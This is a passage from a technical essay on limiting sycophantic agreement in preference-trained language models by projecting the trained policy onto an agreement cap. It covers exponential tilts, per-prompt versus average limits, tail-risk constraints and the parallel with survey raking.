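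If the base policy is a poor standard, developers need another. The personal-advice benchmark includes human answers, which the same judge can score. For factual questions, a natural choice is the rate at which the model gives the wrong answer on neutral prompts. If that rate is 10%, a limit of 10% removes all the agreement that the user's stance caused, while a lower limit also penalises mistakes the model makes without the user's influence. Questions of opinion have no false stance for the gate to find, but they still have a neutral point. If the test presents each two-sided question once from a user on each side, a model that ignores the user's view agrees with the user exactly half the time.

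The constraint should normally be an inequality, because an equality at the base rate would make the behaviour more frequent again whenever training had reduced it. In SmolLM3 3B, for instance, preference training reduced the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers from 53.4% to 48.0%, and an equality would return it to 53.4%. Equalities suit targets that a model can miss in either direction, such as mentioning a female character in half of its texts.

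### Per prompt or on average

So far every prompt with a wrong user has had the same rates. Suppose instead that there are two equally common types of these prompts. On the first, the base policy agrees 10% of the time and the trained policy 50%. On the second, the rates are 50% and 70%. The averages are still 30% for the base policy and 60% for the trained policy.

| | Base | Trained | Average limit | Separate limits |
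|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 10% | 50% | 21.3% | 10% |
| Second type | 50% | 70% | 38.7% | 50% |
| Average | 30% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| KL divergence from the trained policy (nats) | – | 0 | 0.192 | 0.228 |

Under an average limit, the first type stays at about twice its base rate, and the second type drops below its base rate to compensate. Separate limits return both types to their base rates but require 19% more divergence. If training has made the model worse mainly on questions where it used to be reliable, an average limit leaves much of that damage in place.

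Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, two responses have harm scores of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero, although the second response is unsafe. They also trained a model whose average score was within the limit while nearly half of its responses were unsafe, and further training under the average limit didn't make it safer. Replacing each score $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$, so that very safe responses can't offset unsafe ones, reduced the number of unsafe responses. This replacement has no effect on a binary agreement feature, which is never negative. With such a feature, low agreement rates on some prompts offset high rates on others, and only limits on smaller sets of prompts can prevent this.

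The most fine-grained version of the constraint sets a separate limit for each prompt. Shapira and colleagues derive the exact penalty for each prompt, then recommend a single shared penalty because separate ones take a lot of computation and may not carry over to new prompts. Estimating each penalty requires sampling many responses. With 64 responses from each policy to a prompt of the first type, the estimated change in log-odds has a standard error of about 0.5, while the true value is 2.2. Even that precision would require 128,000 responses for a thousand prompts. A user's new prompt would have no precomputed penalty, so the developers would have to train a predictor to supply one.

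An average limit can also fail on new prompts, because it holds only for the mix of prompts on which developers set it. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use one shared penalty and caution that it can be sensitive to a mismatch between calibration and deployment prompts. If 80% of real prompts in the example are of the first type, the policy repaired under the average limit agrees 24.8% of the time, which again makes it more sycophantic than the base policy, which would agree 18% of the time.

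As a workable compromise, developers might group prompts by subject, wording or how often the base policy agrees, and give each group its own limit and penalty. A change in the mix of groups then can't push agreement above the base rate, as long as the prompts within each group stay similar. The two kinds of challenge that Blank and colleagues tested on OLMo 3 are obvious candidates for separate groups, because the rates before preference training were about 12% and 97%, and an average would be far from both. Within a group, higher agreement on some prompts can still be offset by lower agreement on others, and every extra group needs enough samples to estimate its penalty.

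### Rare but severe failures

A limit on an average can also allow rare but dangerous responses. Suppose a response gets a severity score of 0 if it corrects the user, 1 if it agrees with a harmless error such as the one about the Great Wall, and 100 if it agrees with a plan to stop taking essential medicine. One policy agrees with harmless errors in 30% of its responses and never agrees with dangerous plans. Another agrees with harmless errors in 20% of its responses and with dangerous plans in 0.1%. Both have an average severity of 0.3.

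A limit on a high quantile may not help. The 99th percentile is 1 for both policies, because the dangerous responses lie beyond it. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) objects to quantiles for this reason and prefers *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average over the worst x% of outcomes for a chosen x. For the worst 1%, CVaR is 1 for the first policy and 10.9 for the second.

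CVaR fits less neatly into the projection than an average does. For a severity score $Z$ and a worst share $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z - t,\, 0)\big] \right\}.$$

With $t$ fixed, a limit on this quantity is an ordinary moment constraint whose feature is the excess over $t$. But the best $t$ depends on the policy, and a mixture of two policies that each satisfy a CVaR limit can violate that limit. The set of permitted policies is then not convex, so there may be more than one closest policy.

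*Stochastic dominance* avoids this difficulty by requiring that the new policy exceed each severity level no more often than a reference policy does. Each requirement is a moment constraint, so together they define a convex set with a single closest policy. For a binary feature, dominance reduces to the ordinary cap on the rate, so tail constraints matter only if the feature records severity.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, train models with a relaxed form of dominance. Their method, RAD, requires

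$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q),\, 0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where $Q(q)$ is the harm score at quantile $q$ and the weights $w$ can emphasise the worst outcomes. The formula adds up improvements without subtracting deteriorations, so a policy could satisfy it while getting worse at some quantiles. The guarantee of lower risk applies only if such deteriorations vanish, which the study says typically happens near the end of training.

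The experiment used Qwen2.5-3B and compared seven weightings against Safe RLHF, a method that caps the average harm score. The table shows four of the seven. The second column gives the share of responses classed as safe by the harm model used in training. The last column comes from HarmBench, a separate set of adversarial prompts, with GPT-4o-mini judging which response was less harmful.

| Method | Safe responses | Wins and losses against Safe RLHF |
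|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% and 40% |
| RAD, one high quantile | 88% | 40% and 32% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 29% and 25% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28% and 20% |

Equal weights did about as well as Safe RLHF, as expected, because at convergence they also limit average harm. CVaR weights reduced the tail risk they targeted, but average harm was slightly higher than under Safe RLHF, and the reward model rated the responses as less helpful. With only three training runs per method, several of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The results suggest that emphasising the tail can reduce tail risk while making other measures worse, but they come from one small model.

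Rare failures are also hard to train away because they seldom appear in samples. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this by sampling low-reward outputs more often, so the model gets more updates from them.

If no failure is acceptable, developers can forbid it outright. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) do this token by token in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, removing every next token after which the estimated chance of a safe response falls below a threshold $c$. Under this rule, the policy closest to the original deletes the forbidden tokens and rescales the rest in proportion, whereas a limit on the average leaves some probability on everything. The stricter rule sometimes interferes with responses that would have been safe anyway. If the original model is safe 90% of the time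 on every prompt and $c = 0.3$, then by their bound this happens to at most 4.8% of safe responses. The bound assumes the exact chance of a safe response is known, so with a learned estimate they choose the threshold using held-out data.

### Leaving room for sampling error

When the limit binds, the projected policy meets it exactly, so its compliance is hard to certify. Suppose developers test a repaired model on 1,000 independent prompts, with one response each, and want 95% confidence that its agreement rate is at most 30%. The measured rate must be about 27.7% or lower. A model that truly agrees 30% of the time would pass roughly one test in twenty. To pass nine times in ten, a model needs a true rate of about 26%, and setting that as the target raises the minimum divergence from 0.184 to 0.238 nats.

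Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build this allowance into training. Their method, HC-RLHF, replaces the limit on the average harm score with

$$\text{mean} + K \times \text{standard deviation} \;\le\; \tau,$$

where $K$ grows with the required confidence and shrinks with more data. The trained model then takes a test on held-out prompts. If the upper confidence bound on its average harm score is within the limit, the method returns the model, and otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The developers can then go back to an earlier model. If the test's statistical assumptions hold, the chance of returning a model that breaks the limit is at most a level $\delta$ that the developers choose.

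With $\delta = 0.1$, none of 30 trials on a 1.5-billion-parameter model returned an unsafe model. This is consistent with the guarantee, but 30 trials without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 10%. In a comparison at five limits, with one run each, HC-RLHF met all five limits and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

High confidence in an average does not protect against rare severe failures. Given enough data, both policies in the severity example would pass a test that average severity is at most 0.4. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts follow the same distribution as the test prompts, and it applies only to harm as the scoring model measures it.

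## Solving for the closest policy

Once the feature, the gate and the limit are fixed, we can use calculus to derive the closest policy in closed form. It is an *exponential tilt* of the trained policy, which multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of a weighted feature and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. When the feature is binary, the tilt lowers the probability of all agreeing responses by one factor and raises the probability of all other responses by another.

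### Deriving the tilt

For a single prompt where the user is wrong, let $\tau(y)$ be the trained policy's probability of response $y$, and let $c$ be the limit on the agreement rate. We want the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that minimise the KL divergence from $\tau$ while keeping the agreement rate at or below $c$ and summing to one.

Lagrange's method attaches a price to each of these two conditions and adds the charges to the divergence:

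$$L = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\tau(y)} + \eta\Big(\sum_y \pi(y)A(y) - c\Big) + \nu\Big(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\Big).$$

At the minimum, a tiny change in any one probability leaves $L$ unchanged, so the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\tau(y)} + 1 + \eta A(y) + \nu = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives $\tau(y)\,e^{-\eta A(y)}$ times the factor $e^{-1-\nu}$. That factor is the same for every response, so it must be whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. The solution is therefore

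$$\pi_\eta(y) = \frac{\tau(y)\,e^{-\eta A(y)}}{Z_\eta}, \qquad Z_\eta = \sum_y \tau(y)\,e^{-\eta A(y)}.$$

The number $\eta$ is the *tilt strength*. Agreeing responses have their weight divided by $e^{\eta}$ and the others keep theirs, so the tilt subtracts $\eta$ from the log-odds of agreement. If the trained policy agrees at rate $t$, reaching the limit takes a tilt strength of

$$\eta = \log\frac{t}{1-t} - \log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

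In the running example, the odds of agreement have to fall from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 0.3/0.7 = 0.429, a factor of 3.5, so $\eta = \log 3.5 = 1.25$. The total weight of the agreeing responses falls from 0.6 to 0.6/3.5 = 0.171 and the others keep their 0.4, so $Z_\eta = 0.571$. After rescaling, each agreeing response has $(1/3.5)/0.571 = 0.5$ times its old probability, and every other response has $1/0.571 = 1.75$ times its old probability. These are the factors in the Great Wall table, and the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is the 0.184 nats calculated earlier.

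The tilt strength $\eta$ is also the rate at which the KL divergence from the original policy rises as the limit tightens. Lowering the limit by one percentage point adds about 0.0125 nats at a limit of 30%, and about twice as much at a limit of 10%, where $\eta$ is 2.60.

### Why no other policy is closer

Setting derivatives to zero only produces a candidate. To confirm it, Shapira and colleagues use an identity that holds for every policy $\pi$ with a finite divergence from $\tau$:

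$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\eta) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\eta\,\|\,\tau) + \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A]\big).$$

To derive it, split $\log(\pi/\tau)$ into $\log(\pi/\pi_\eta) + \log(\pi_\eta/\tau)$, replace the second part with $-\eta A - \log Z_\eta$, and average under $\pi$.

We now choose $\eta$ so that the tilted policy agrees at exactly the rate $c$. Any policy within the limit agrees at most that often, so the last term is zero or positive. (The published proof calls it nonpositive, a sign error that doesn't affect the result.) The first term can't be negative either, so no permitted policy is closer to $\tau$ than $\pi_\eta$. A tie would require $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\eta) = 0$, which means that $\pi$ is $\pi_\eta$, so the closest policy is unique. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives most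 of the theory this way, from one identity and the fact that KL divergence is never negative, without multipliers.

For a policy that meets the limit exactly, the last term is zero, which leaves the Pythagorean relation from the Great Wall example. The term is positive for a policy that goes below the limit, and this adds to the total. For example, a policy that never agrees but keeps the trained policy's mix of corrections lies 0.36 nats from the projected policy. The other two terms are 0.18 and $1.25 \times 0.3 = 0.38$, so the total is 0.92 nats.

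### When the limit binds and when a solution exists

The multiplier $\eta$ can't be negative, because the constraint is an upper limit. If the trained policy exceeds the limit on a prompt, $\eta$ is positive and the projection lowers the agreement rate to exactly $c$. If the policy is already within the limit, $\eta$ is zero and the projection leaves the policy unchanged on that prompt. Optimisation theorists call this condition *complementary slackness* and write it as $\eta\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[A] - c) = 0$.

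Software has to enforce the sign of $\eta$ explicitly. If the trained policy agrees 20% of the time and the limit is 30%, the log-odds formula gives $\eta = -0.54$, and applying that tilt would raise agreement to 30%. Huang and colleagues point out that an earlier method for constrained training left out this restriction, so it may not solve the intended problem.

A closest policy exists as long as some permitted policy has a finite divergence from the trained one. For an agreement limit, this only requires that the trained policy sometimes does something other than agree, because reweighting can't lower the agreement rate of a policy that always agrees. Csiszar also proved that if some permitted policy at finite divergence gives positive probability to everything the trained policy can produce, then so does the projected policy. The projection therefore makes responses rarer without removing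 them entirely, unless the limit can't be met otherwise.

His theorem requires the set of permitted policies to be closed, meaning that a sequence of permitted policies can't converge to a forbidden one. *The Information Projection in Moment Inequality Models* (2021) shows that this holds for any number of "at most" constraints, even infinitely many, if the features satisfy a mild condition on their tails, as any score between 0 and 1 does.

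For the solution to be a tilt with a finite $\eta$, the limit must also lie strictly inside the range of averages that policies can reach. Dymetman proves this for discrete responses, as do Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025) in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, who fine-tune image, protein and language models to hit chosen averages. A limit of zero is on the edge of the range. The closest policy then gives zero probability to every agreeing response. No tilt with a finite $\eta$ does this, but Khalifa and colleagues note that tilts can get arbitrarily close to that policy. In the running example, the agreement rate is 1.0% at $\eta = 5$ and 0.007% at $\eta = 10$. A no-amplification limit set separately for each prompt has the same problem on any prompt where the base policy never agrees.

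### Many prompts and features

With several features $g_1, g_2, \dots$ and a limit on the average of each, the same derivation gives each feature its own tilt strength:

$$\pi_\eta(y \mid x) = \frac{\tau(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(-\sum_i \eta_i\, g_i(x,y)\big)}{Z_\eta(x)}.$$

Finding several tilt strengths at once is harder than finding one, because each affects the averages of the other features.

An average limit reduces the log-odds of agreement equally on every prompt because only the normaliser $Z_\eta(x)$ depends on the prompt $x$. In the earlier example with two types of prompt, the average limit lowers the log-odds by 1.31 for both types, whereas separate limits lower them by 2.20 for the first and 0.85 for the second. Where a gate sets the feature to zero, the exponential equals one and the policy doesn't change.

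Tilts of the same feature add up. If developers project onto a 30% limit and later decide on 20%, they can tilt the projected policy again, by 0.54. The two tilts then total 1.79, the same as the tilt for a direct projection from 60% to 20%, so the final policy is the same either way.

### The same policy from constrained training

Developers could also have included the limit in preference training, by maximising reward minus $\beta$ times KL over only the policies that agree at most 30% of the time. If the idealised formula for the trained policy holds, this gives the same result as training without the limit and projecting afterwards.

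To prove it, take the logarithm of that formula, $\tau = \pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$, and solve for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\tau(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

Average this under any policy $\pi$ and subtract $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$. The terms in $\log\pi_{\text{base}}$ cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau).$$

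The left side is the training objective, and $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, so one policy scores higher than another exactly when it is closer to $\tau$. The best policy that satisfies the limit is therefore the one closest to $\tau$. In the Great Wall example, using the projected policy lowers the training objective by $0.184\beta$, and returning to the base policy lowers it by $0.585\beta$.

Substituting the formula for $\tau$ into the tilt gives

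$$\pi_{\text{projected}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y) - \lambda A(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \lambda = \beta\eta.$$

Ordinary training would produce this policy if it used the *corrected reward* $r - \lambda A$, which subtracts a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from every agreeing response. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty in the running example is 0.125. Unlike $\eta$, $\lambda$ is in units of reward, so developers have to change it whenever they rescale the reward model or change the KL weight.

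When the limit is the base policy's own rate, the penalty has a closed form. Let $p$ be that rate, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ again be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the base policy's agreeing and other responses. Under the corrected reward, the agreement rate is

$$\frac{p\,m_1 e^{-\eta}}{p\,m_1 e^{-\eta} + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

This equals $p$ only if $m_1 e^{-\eta} = m_0$. Including the case where no penalty is needed,

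$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

This is Theorem 6 of Shapira and colleagues, whose version has $1/\beta$ in front of the logarithm because their $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the KL weight. In the Great Wall example, $m_1/m_0$ is 3.5, which again gives $\eta = 1.25$. Training also multiplied the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, so developers can estimate the two rates from samples and calculate $\eta$ without the reward model.

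The correct penalty comes from comparing averages of $e^{r/\beta}$, because training reweights responses by that quantity. A penalty equal to the mean reward gap would give agreeing and correcting responses the same reward on average. In the Great Wall example that gap is $1.50\beta$, and such a penalty would reduce agreement to 25%, below the limit.

Real training departs from this result in two ways. First, a neural network can't represent every distribution. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* considers the case where the only available policies are those produced by steering a model's internal activations. Maximising reward minus weighted KL then finds the available policy closest to the ideal one. By the same reasoning, training a network on $r - \lambda A$ finds the available policy closest to the projected policy, and its agreement rate may not be exactly 30%. Smith and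 colleagues expect the difference to be small when the model class is expressive.

Second, the trained model may not be the optimum that the formula describes, perhaps because its developers stopped early or used no KL penalty. Retraining the base policy on the corrected reward would then give the projection of that optimum rather than of the trained model. The developers can avoid this by starting from the trained model, using $-\lambda A$ as the only reward, and penalising divergence from the trained model with weight $\beta$. After rescaling, the optimum is $\tau(y)\,e^{-\lambda A(y)/\beta}$, which is the projection of the trained model, however it was trained. One of the two methods that Smith and colleagues propose has this form.

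### What the projection leaves alone

With a binary feature, the tilt rescales each group uniformly, so the relative frequencies within each group stay the same:

$$\pi_{\text{projected}}(y \mid A = a) = \tau(y \mid A = a) \quad \text{for } a = 0, 1.$$

This is why the explanations in the Great Wall example survived the repair. But the repair also leaves in place any harm that training did within a group.

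Some responses that avoid agreeing with the user are evasive, and others replace the user's mistake with a different one. Suppose that 80% of the base policy's non-agreeing responses are accurate corrections, but only 50% of the trained policy's are.

| | Base | Trained | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Corrects accurately | 56% | 20% | 35% |
| Does neither | 14% | 20% | 35% |

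The projected policy meets the limit and gives accurate corrections more often than the trained policy, but far less often than the base policy. It also gives answers of the third kind more often than either. A test that measured only agreement would show a full recovery. Developers could add a second constraint that requires accurate corrections in at least 56% of answers, which would raise the minimum divergence from 0.184 to 0.319 nats.

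The agreeing group can change just as much. In the earlier example, where one rare, eloquent kind of response raised agreement to 93%, projection returns the rate to 30%, but 99.9% of the agreeing responses are of the eloquent kind, compared with 1% under the base policy. If eloquence makes a false claim more convincing, users are worse off than before training, even though the model agrees with them no more often.

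A graded score changes the mix of responses within the agreeing group. If brief agreements score 0.5 and elaborate ones score 1, the log-weight of the brief ones falls by only half as much.

### Other measures of distance

KL divergence belongs to a family called *f-divergences*. Each member has the form

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\tau) = \sum_y \tau(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\tau(y)}\right),$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. Taking $f(t) = t\log t$ gives the divergence used so far, which machine-learning papers often call reverse KL. Taking $f(t) = -\log t$ gives KL with the two policies swapped, or forward KL. Taking $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence.

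For one binary feature on one prompt, the tilted policy is a closest policy under every f-divergence, although the distance varies (0.184 nats for KL and 0.192 for the swapped version). By the *data-processing inequality*, merging outcomes into groups never increases an f-divergence, so the divergence between two policies is at least as large as the divergence between their agreement rates. These divergences are equal when the new policy rescales each group uniformly, as the tilt does. Because $f$ is convex, moving the agreement rate further from 60% never lowers the divergence, so the best permitted rate is 30%.

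The projected policy is the only closest policy if $f$ is strictly convex. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, doesn't meet this condition. Under total variation, a policy that moves all 30 points from elaborate agreement to unexplained corrections is as close as the projected policy.

The choice of divergence does matter with graded scores or averages over prompts. The table applies three divergences to two earlier examples: the graded score just described, with its limit set at the base policy's average, and the 30% limit on the average over two types of prompt.

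| | Trained | KL | Swapped KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded score: agrees briefly | 20% | 15.0% | 11.8% | 20.0% |
| Graded score: agrees and elaborates | 40% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 10.0% |
| Average limit: first type of prompt | 50% | 21.3% | 23.7% | 17.4% |
| Average limit: second type of prompt | 70% | 38.7% | 36.3% | 42.6% |

The differences come from how much each divergence penalises large cuts to a response's probability. Swapped KL becomes infinite if the new policy drops any response that the old one could give, so it penalises making any response very rare. Chi-squared penalises large cuts less, and under a strict enough limit its solution removes some responses altogether. With several constraints, the divergences can also give different policies even if every feature is binary. Survey statisticians face the same choice of divergence when they adjust weights.

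The mathematics doesn't require KL here, but KL has practical advantages. *ReSPO* (2026), which uses a KL projection to stabilise reinforcement learning from old samples, explains that the condition for the KL optimum is additive in logarithms, so a constraint enters as a multiplying factor. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) includes a table of optimal policies in which the reverse KL solution is a product, with the normaliser as a single factor outside it. In the forward KL solution, the normaliser is inside a reciprocal, so the ratio between two responses' probabilities depends on it. Smith and colleagues chose KL simply because it is tractable for several kinds of model.

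The strongest reason to use this divergence here is that projection then gives the same policy as constrained training, because the penalty in preference training uses the same divergence. With any other divergence, the policy closest to the trained one would generally differ from the one that training under the constraint would have produced.

Developers make a separate choice of divergence when they fit a model to the projected policy. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) explains that every divergence leads to the same model if the network can represent the target exactly, but that the results can otherwise differ considerably.

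### Prompts where the trained policy almost always agrees

The rarer the trained policy's non-agreeing responses are, the more the projection has to magnify them to reach the same 30% limit.

| Trained agreement rate | Tilt strength | Factor for non-agreeing responses | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.25 | 1.75 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 3.04 | 7 | 1.03 |
| 99% | 5.44 | 70 | 2.62 |
| 99.9% | 7.75 | 700 | 4.22 |

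In the last row, non-agreeing responses rise from one in a thousand to seven tenths of the model's answers after the repair. Because the mix within that group doesn't change, any flaws in it become more common by the same factor. If a tenth of those rare responses were garbled, garbled text would go from one answer in 10,000 to 7% of all answers. Developers would be unlikely to notice the problem in advance, since a thousand samples from the trained policy would contain about one non-agreeing response of any kind.

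Smith and colleagues increased the probability of a rare outcome in a simulation. But their outcomes were single numbers drawn from a mixture of bell curves, so a rare one couldn't be badly written, as a rare sentence can be.

OLMo 3 7B had such a high rate, 96.7%, when users named a wrong answer. A no-amplification limit would leave that rate unchanged. If every prompt had the same rate, a limit of 30% would multiply the probability of the remaining responses by 21, and the new policy's KL divergence from the original would be 1.8 nats.

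A shared tilt strength avoids the extreme factors but does little for these prompts. A tilt of 1.25 lowers a rate of 99.9% only to 99.7%, so meeting an average limit requires larger reductions on other prompts. In principle the rate never reaches 100%, because a standard language model gives every possible text some probability, as Go and colleagues note. But many deployed systems discard the least likely tokens when they generate text. If this removes every possible correction, the deployed policy always agrees, and tilting it cannot change that.

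## The same calculation in survey weighting

Survey statisticians have used the same projection since the 1940s to correct samples that don't match the population. Suppose a polling firm interviews 1,000 adults, 600 of them graduates, but the census shows that only 30% of adults have degrees. The firm can count each graduate as half a person and each non-graduate as 1.75 people. The 600 graduates then stand for 300 people and the 400 others for 700. In the running example, the projection rescales agreeing responses by the same factor of 0.5 and non-agreeing responses by the same factor of 1.75. The tilt strength, 1.25, is the logarithm of the ratio between these factors, 3.5.

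The comparison is useful because researchers have checked weighted polls against reliable population figures, so they know roughly how much error weighting removes and when it increases the error.

### Matching several totals

Real polls have to match several totals. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, describe a population that is 48% male and 52% female, in which 40% have at most a high-school education, 31% have some college and 29% are college graduates. The usual method is *raking*, also known as iterative proportional fitting. The pollster first adjusts the weights to give the right shares of men and women, then does the same for education. The second adjustment usually changes the shares of men and women, so the pollster repeats both steps until both sets of shares are right. Raking doesn't require the population share of each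 combination, such as female college graduates, which is often unknown.

Deming and Stephan made raking popular in 1940 but apparently misunderstood what it computes, as Deville and Särndal note in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling* (1990). Deming and Stephan wanted to minimise a sum of squared changes, which raking doesn't do. Ireland and Kullback showed in 1968 that each adjustment is a KL projection onto the distributions with the right shares for one variable, and that the limit is the projection onto the distributions with the right shares for every variable. Their proof of convergence had a gap, which Csiszar closed in 1975.

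His argument uses the Pythagorean relation. Let $Q_n$ be the weighted distribution after $n$ adjustments and $Q$ the closest distribution that matches every total. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_{n-1}) = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_n) + \mathrm{KL}(Q_n\,\|\,Q_{n-1}).$$

Each adjustment therefore reduces the divergence from the answer by exactly the size of the adjustment. The starting divergence is finite, so the adjustments must shrink towards zero, and if no adjustment changes the weights, they match every total. The final weights also have the form of a tilt. Each adjustment multiplies the weights by a factor that depends on one variable, so the logarithm of the final weight is a sum with one term per variable.

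The variables here are categories, but *Generalized Iterative Scaling for Log-Linear Models* (Darroch and Ratcliff, 1972) extends iterative scaling to averages of numerical scores, so the method also covers graded features.

Raking converges only if the sample includes people with the right combinations of characteristics. Suppose half of a population has a degree and 40% is under 40, but the sample includes no graduates aged 40 or over. Every graduate in the weighted sample is then under 40, so no weights can match both totals. Pukelsheim and Simeone (2009), in *On the Iterative Proportional Fitting Procedure*, prove that raking eventually oscillates in such cases. Here it would alternate between a weighted sample with 40% graduates and one with 50% under 40. They also give a formula for the smallest achievable error (10 percentage points in this case), which a pollster can calculate before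 starting. A trained policy that never produces some combination of features can cause the same problem.

### From respondents to responses

The table shows how the parts of the two problems correspond. A person's initial weight in a survey is usually one divided by their chance of selection.

| Survey | Policy |
|---|---|
| Respondent | Response |
| Initial weight | Probability under the trained policy |
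| Group, such as graduates | Value of the feature, such as agreement |
| Population share (30%) | Limit (30%) |
| Final weight divided by initial weight (0.5 or 1.75) | Tilt factor after rescaling (0.5 or 1.75) |
| Weighted sample | Projected policy |

A limit on agreement is a choice, whereas a population share is a fact. The limit also normally applies in only one direction, while pollsters match the population share whether the sample has too many graduates or too few.

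The repair must also leave the frequency of each prompt unchanged, because users decide which prompts to send. In survey terms, each prompt is a group with a known share. Take the earlier example with two equally common types of prompt, on which the trained policy agrees 50% and 70% of the time. If developers pooled all the responses and weighted agreeing ones by 0.5 and non-agreeing ones by 1.75, the pool would show 30% agreement. But the first type would grow from 50% to 56% of the pool, because it has more non-agreeing responses. Part of the drop in agreement would therefore come from the changed mix of prompts. On the real mix, the policy would agree 31.1% of the time.

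Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one for each prompt restores the real mix. If $\rho(x)$ is the frequency of prompt $x$, the closest joint distribution of prompts and responses is

$$\rho(x)\,\tau(y \mid x)\;\frac{1}{Z_\eta(x)}\;e^{-\eta A(x,y)}.$$

The factor $1/Z_\eta(x)$ is the raking weight for the prompt, and $e^{-\eta A}$ is the weight for agreement. Csiszár proved that if a distribution of this form meets all the constraints, it is the projection. Developers could find it by raking. The first adjustment for agreement uses a tilt strength of 1.253, and rescaling each prompt then leaves the agreement rate at 31.1%. A second adjustment brings the total tilt to 1.305 and the rate to 30.04%. With further cycles, the tilt settles at 1.307, the value found earlier for the average limit.

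### When weighting removes bias

Pollsters weight by education to get better estimates of other things, such as turnout. Suppose that in the 1,000-person poll, 80% of the graduates and 60% of the others voted. The unweighted estimate of turnout is 72%, and weighting lowers it to 66%. But people who answer polls may be more likely to vote than people with the same education who don't answer them. If 70% of graduates and 45% of others in the whole population voted, actual turnout was 52.5%, and weighting removed less than a third of the error.

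In general, let $W_h$ be the population share of group $h$, $m_h$ the average among its respondents and $M_h$ the true average in the group. After weighting, the remaining bias is

$$\sum_h W_h\,(m_h - M_h).$$

This bias is zero if respondents resemble non-respondents within every group. Otherwise, it is zero only if the differences happen to cancel across groups, and interviewing more people of the same kind won't reduce it.

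The same formula applies to a policy. Suppose the limit equals the base policy's agreement rate on each prompt, and let $g$ be any quality that isn't part of the constraint, such as accuracy. The projection returns $g$ to its average under the base policy if training didn't change the average of $g$ within either the agreeing or the non-agreeing responses. The earlier accuracy example fails this condition because training made the non-agreeing responses 30 points less accurate. They make up 70% of the projected policy's output, so the formula puts its accuracy $0.7 \times 30 = 21$ points below the base policy's.

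Pollsters treat every remaining difference from the population as an error, but developers want to keep some differences from the base policy. In the Great Wall example, the explanations are a change within the non-agreeing group, and the projection is useful because it preserves them. So the matching condition should hold for the qualities developers want to restore, but need not hold for those training improved. If it held for every quality, the trained policy would be an exact tilt of the base policy on each prompt. The projection would then return the base policy, which developers could get by going back to the earlier checkpoint.

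### How much bias polls remove

Mercer and colleagues at the Pew Research Center tested the effect of weighting. In June and July 2016, three vendors each supplied more than 10,000 interviews with people who had chosen to join online panels. The questionnaire included 24 questions with benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys, on topics such as voting, smoking and home ownership. They weighted the samples by demographic variables (age, sex, education, race and ethnicity, and region), and then again with four political variables added (party, ideology, voter registration and identification as an evangelical Christian).

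They compared raking with two more elaborate methods, separately and in combination. *Matching* pairs each person in a representative target sample with the most similar respondent and discards the rest of the respondents. *Propensity weighting* estimates how likely each kind of person is to appear in the sample and gives more weight to the under-represented. For each method, they drew 1,000 random subsamples at each of several sizes between 2,000 and 8,000.

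| Weighting | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 |
| Raking on demographic variables | 7.7 |
| Raking on demographic and political variables | 6.3 |
| Best result from any method | 6.0 |

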